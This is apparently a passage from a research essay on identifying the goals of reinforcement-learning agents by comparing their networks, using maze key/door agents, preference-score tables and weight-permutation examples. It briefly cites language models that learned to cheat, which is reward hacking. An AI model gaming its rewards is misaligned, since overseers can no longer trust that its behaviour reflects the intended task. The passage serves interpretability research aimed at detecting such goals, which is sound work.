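Here w lists the current feature values, φ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for every other feature, and c is the value that training gives the object. Suppose c is 1 and all feature values start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so retraining on a red cross only has to add 0.5, split between red and cross.

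| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third agent was most recently rewarded for red crosses, but values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at only 1. Subtracting the first agent's values from the third's leaves 0.25 for red and 0.25 for cross. The difference omits the preference for diamonds and most of the preference for red, because the third agent had both before it was retrained.

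The full model, which lets some features grow faster than others, predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases. A version based only on the last training object was correct in 77.3% of cases, and a version that ignored the order of training was correct in 87.1%. Order therefore mattered little overall, although it mattered in some cases where the objects shared a feature. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Their scores measure behaviour, so they don't show where a network stores these preferences.

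The findings matter for any study that retrains a copy of an agent, because a new reward doesn't necessarily give the copy a new goal. Researchers should measure the agents' preferences before comparing their networks, then group the agents by what they pursue rather than by what they were rewarded for. Brown and Young's agents would be good subjects for such a study because they differ in both their rewards and their goals.

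### The same features, used differently

Two agents can also have different goals while representing the maze in exactly the same way. Suppose that for each possible move both networks compute k, how much closer the move brings the agent to the key, and d, how much closer it brings the agent to the door. The final layer then scores the move:

$$\text{score} = a\,k + b\,d$$

The key agent has a = 1 and b = 0, and the door agent has a = 0 and b = 1. The goal is in how the network reads out its features, so most comparisons of the features themselves would miss it.

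| Comparison | Result if only a and b differ |
|---|---|
| Similarity score on the layer containing k and d | Perfect agreement |
| Probes for k and d | Equally accurate in both agents |
| Crosscoder on that layer | All features shared |
| Key agent's early layers stitched to door agent's final layer | The combined agent walks to the door |
| Strengthening k for one move | Only the key agent becomes more likely to make that move |
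| Subtracting weights, if one agent is a copy of the other | Only a and b differ |

The first three results would be excellent evidence that the agents share a world model, but they would not show that the agents have the same goals. The last three would reveal the difference in goals because they come from testing what the network does with its features.

A network could also store its goal as a constant. For example, a unit whose activation is always 1 in the key agent and always 0 in the door agent could switch later layers between k and d. CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance would ignore this unit, because they subtract each unit's average first. A crosscoder could also miss it, because its separate constant term for each network can absorb the difference. If one agent is a copy of the other, comparing their average activations unit by unit would reveal it.

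Part of an agent's goal may be outside its network. Suppose a lamp always hangs over whichever object earns the reward. Both agents could learn to walk to the lamp, so one would reach keys and the other doors even if their networks were identical. Comparing the networks would then reveal no difference, but moving the lamp would show what both agents were following.

An agent trained from scratch on the key gains little from computing d, so a difference in readout alone seems unlikely in that case. Such a difference is more plausible in agents that have learned many targets, or in a copy retrained so briefly that changing a few late weights was the quickest solution. Similarly, in Wu and Tang's cheating language models, the concept directions barely moved while the models' use of one concept increased.

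### One goal in many forms

The strategy also works only if key agents share something that door agents lack. They may not, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, an objection called multiple realisability. One key agent might plan a route while another follows a gradient of values, and a single network might use several methods. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier could not identify the tasks of up to 1,000 small networks, so they conclude that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in a network's weights.

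Those networks were linear, and each learned to separate two clouds of random points. The two tasks used different pairs of clouds, with different averages and spreads, and in both tasks a straight boundary could separate the clouds perfectly. Linear and nonlinear classifiers both failed to identify a network's task from its raw weights.

Raw weights are a particularly difficult input, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Four tiny linear networks with two inputs and two hidden units show how this can defeat a classifier:

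| Task | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 2 | −x₁ + 2x₂ |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | −x₁ + 2x₂ |

Every weight averages 0.5 in both tasks, so no linear classifier can separate the tasks using the raw weights. A nonlinear classifier could learn these four cases, but ten hidden units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and 1,000 networks would cover very few of those orders.

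The tasks are still easy to tell apart by multiplying each linear network's weight matrices together. The product gives the function the network computes, which is (2, −1) for both A networks and (−1, 2) for both B networks. For nonlinear networks, researchers can match the units before comparing weights, or compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. Failure to distinguish the tasks using raw weights therefore doesn't imply failure using activations, let alone behaviour. Repeating the experiment with the matrix products would show how much of the failure came from the arbitrary order of the units.

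The argument from multiple realisability is stronger than the experiment. Reordering units can't make a planner look like an agent that follows values, and if key agents use several such methods, the seed baseline will be large and may hide any effect of the reward. Starting all the agents from a common trained network should reduce this variety. Researchers could also look for a common effect instead of a common form. For example, they could find whatever makes each agent go to the key and check whether editing it redirects that agent. They would have to search each network separately, but the networks could store the goal in different ways.

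### Habits instead of a goal

A small agent may have no unified goal to find. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 forum post by Alexander Turner, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent was never rewarded after thinking about its reward button, training never strengthened such thoughts, so the agent would not press the button for the sake of reward.

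Under that argument, the agent could still have some other goal, such as reaching keys. A more radical view is that the key agent has only habits triggered by particular contexts. It might turn left when it sees a key on the left, turn back at a dead end, and take the right-hand corridor when no key is in sight. In a familiar maze, these habits could look just like pursuing a goal, and if they already earn the full reward, nothing in training favors replacing them with a planner. The reflexes in the Craftax agent, where small transplants of weights increased particular activities, fit this view well.

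In a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, mice learned a general structure of progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as showing that the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing that particular goal. If the key and door agents both had a feature for "almost there", subtraction would remove it as shared knowledge, even though it helped each agent reach its target.

Brown and Young found that a single score per object predicted most of the agents' choices. These consistent preferences could come from habits, because separate attractions to red things and to crosses would also produce a consistent ranking. A model that adds up feature values fits most of the pattern, with a prediction error of 0.125 compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Fitting a separate value for every object for each agent reduced the error to 0.092, but this required more than twice as many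 fitted numbers, so the improvement is only weak evidence of anything beyond separate attractions.

If agents act on separate habits rather than a unified goal, comparing a key agent with a door agent would reveal many small differences, each of which matters only in certain situations. Habits that both agents need, such as turning back at dead ends, would cancel out. Researchers could test for this by finding an edit that redirects the key agent to the door in one kind of maze, then trying the same edit in mazes where the door is behind the agent, out of sight or beyond a detour. With the edit, an agent with a unified goal should head for the door in all of these mazes, while an agent with separate habits would need a different edit for each.
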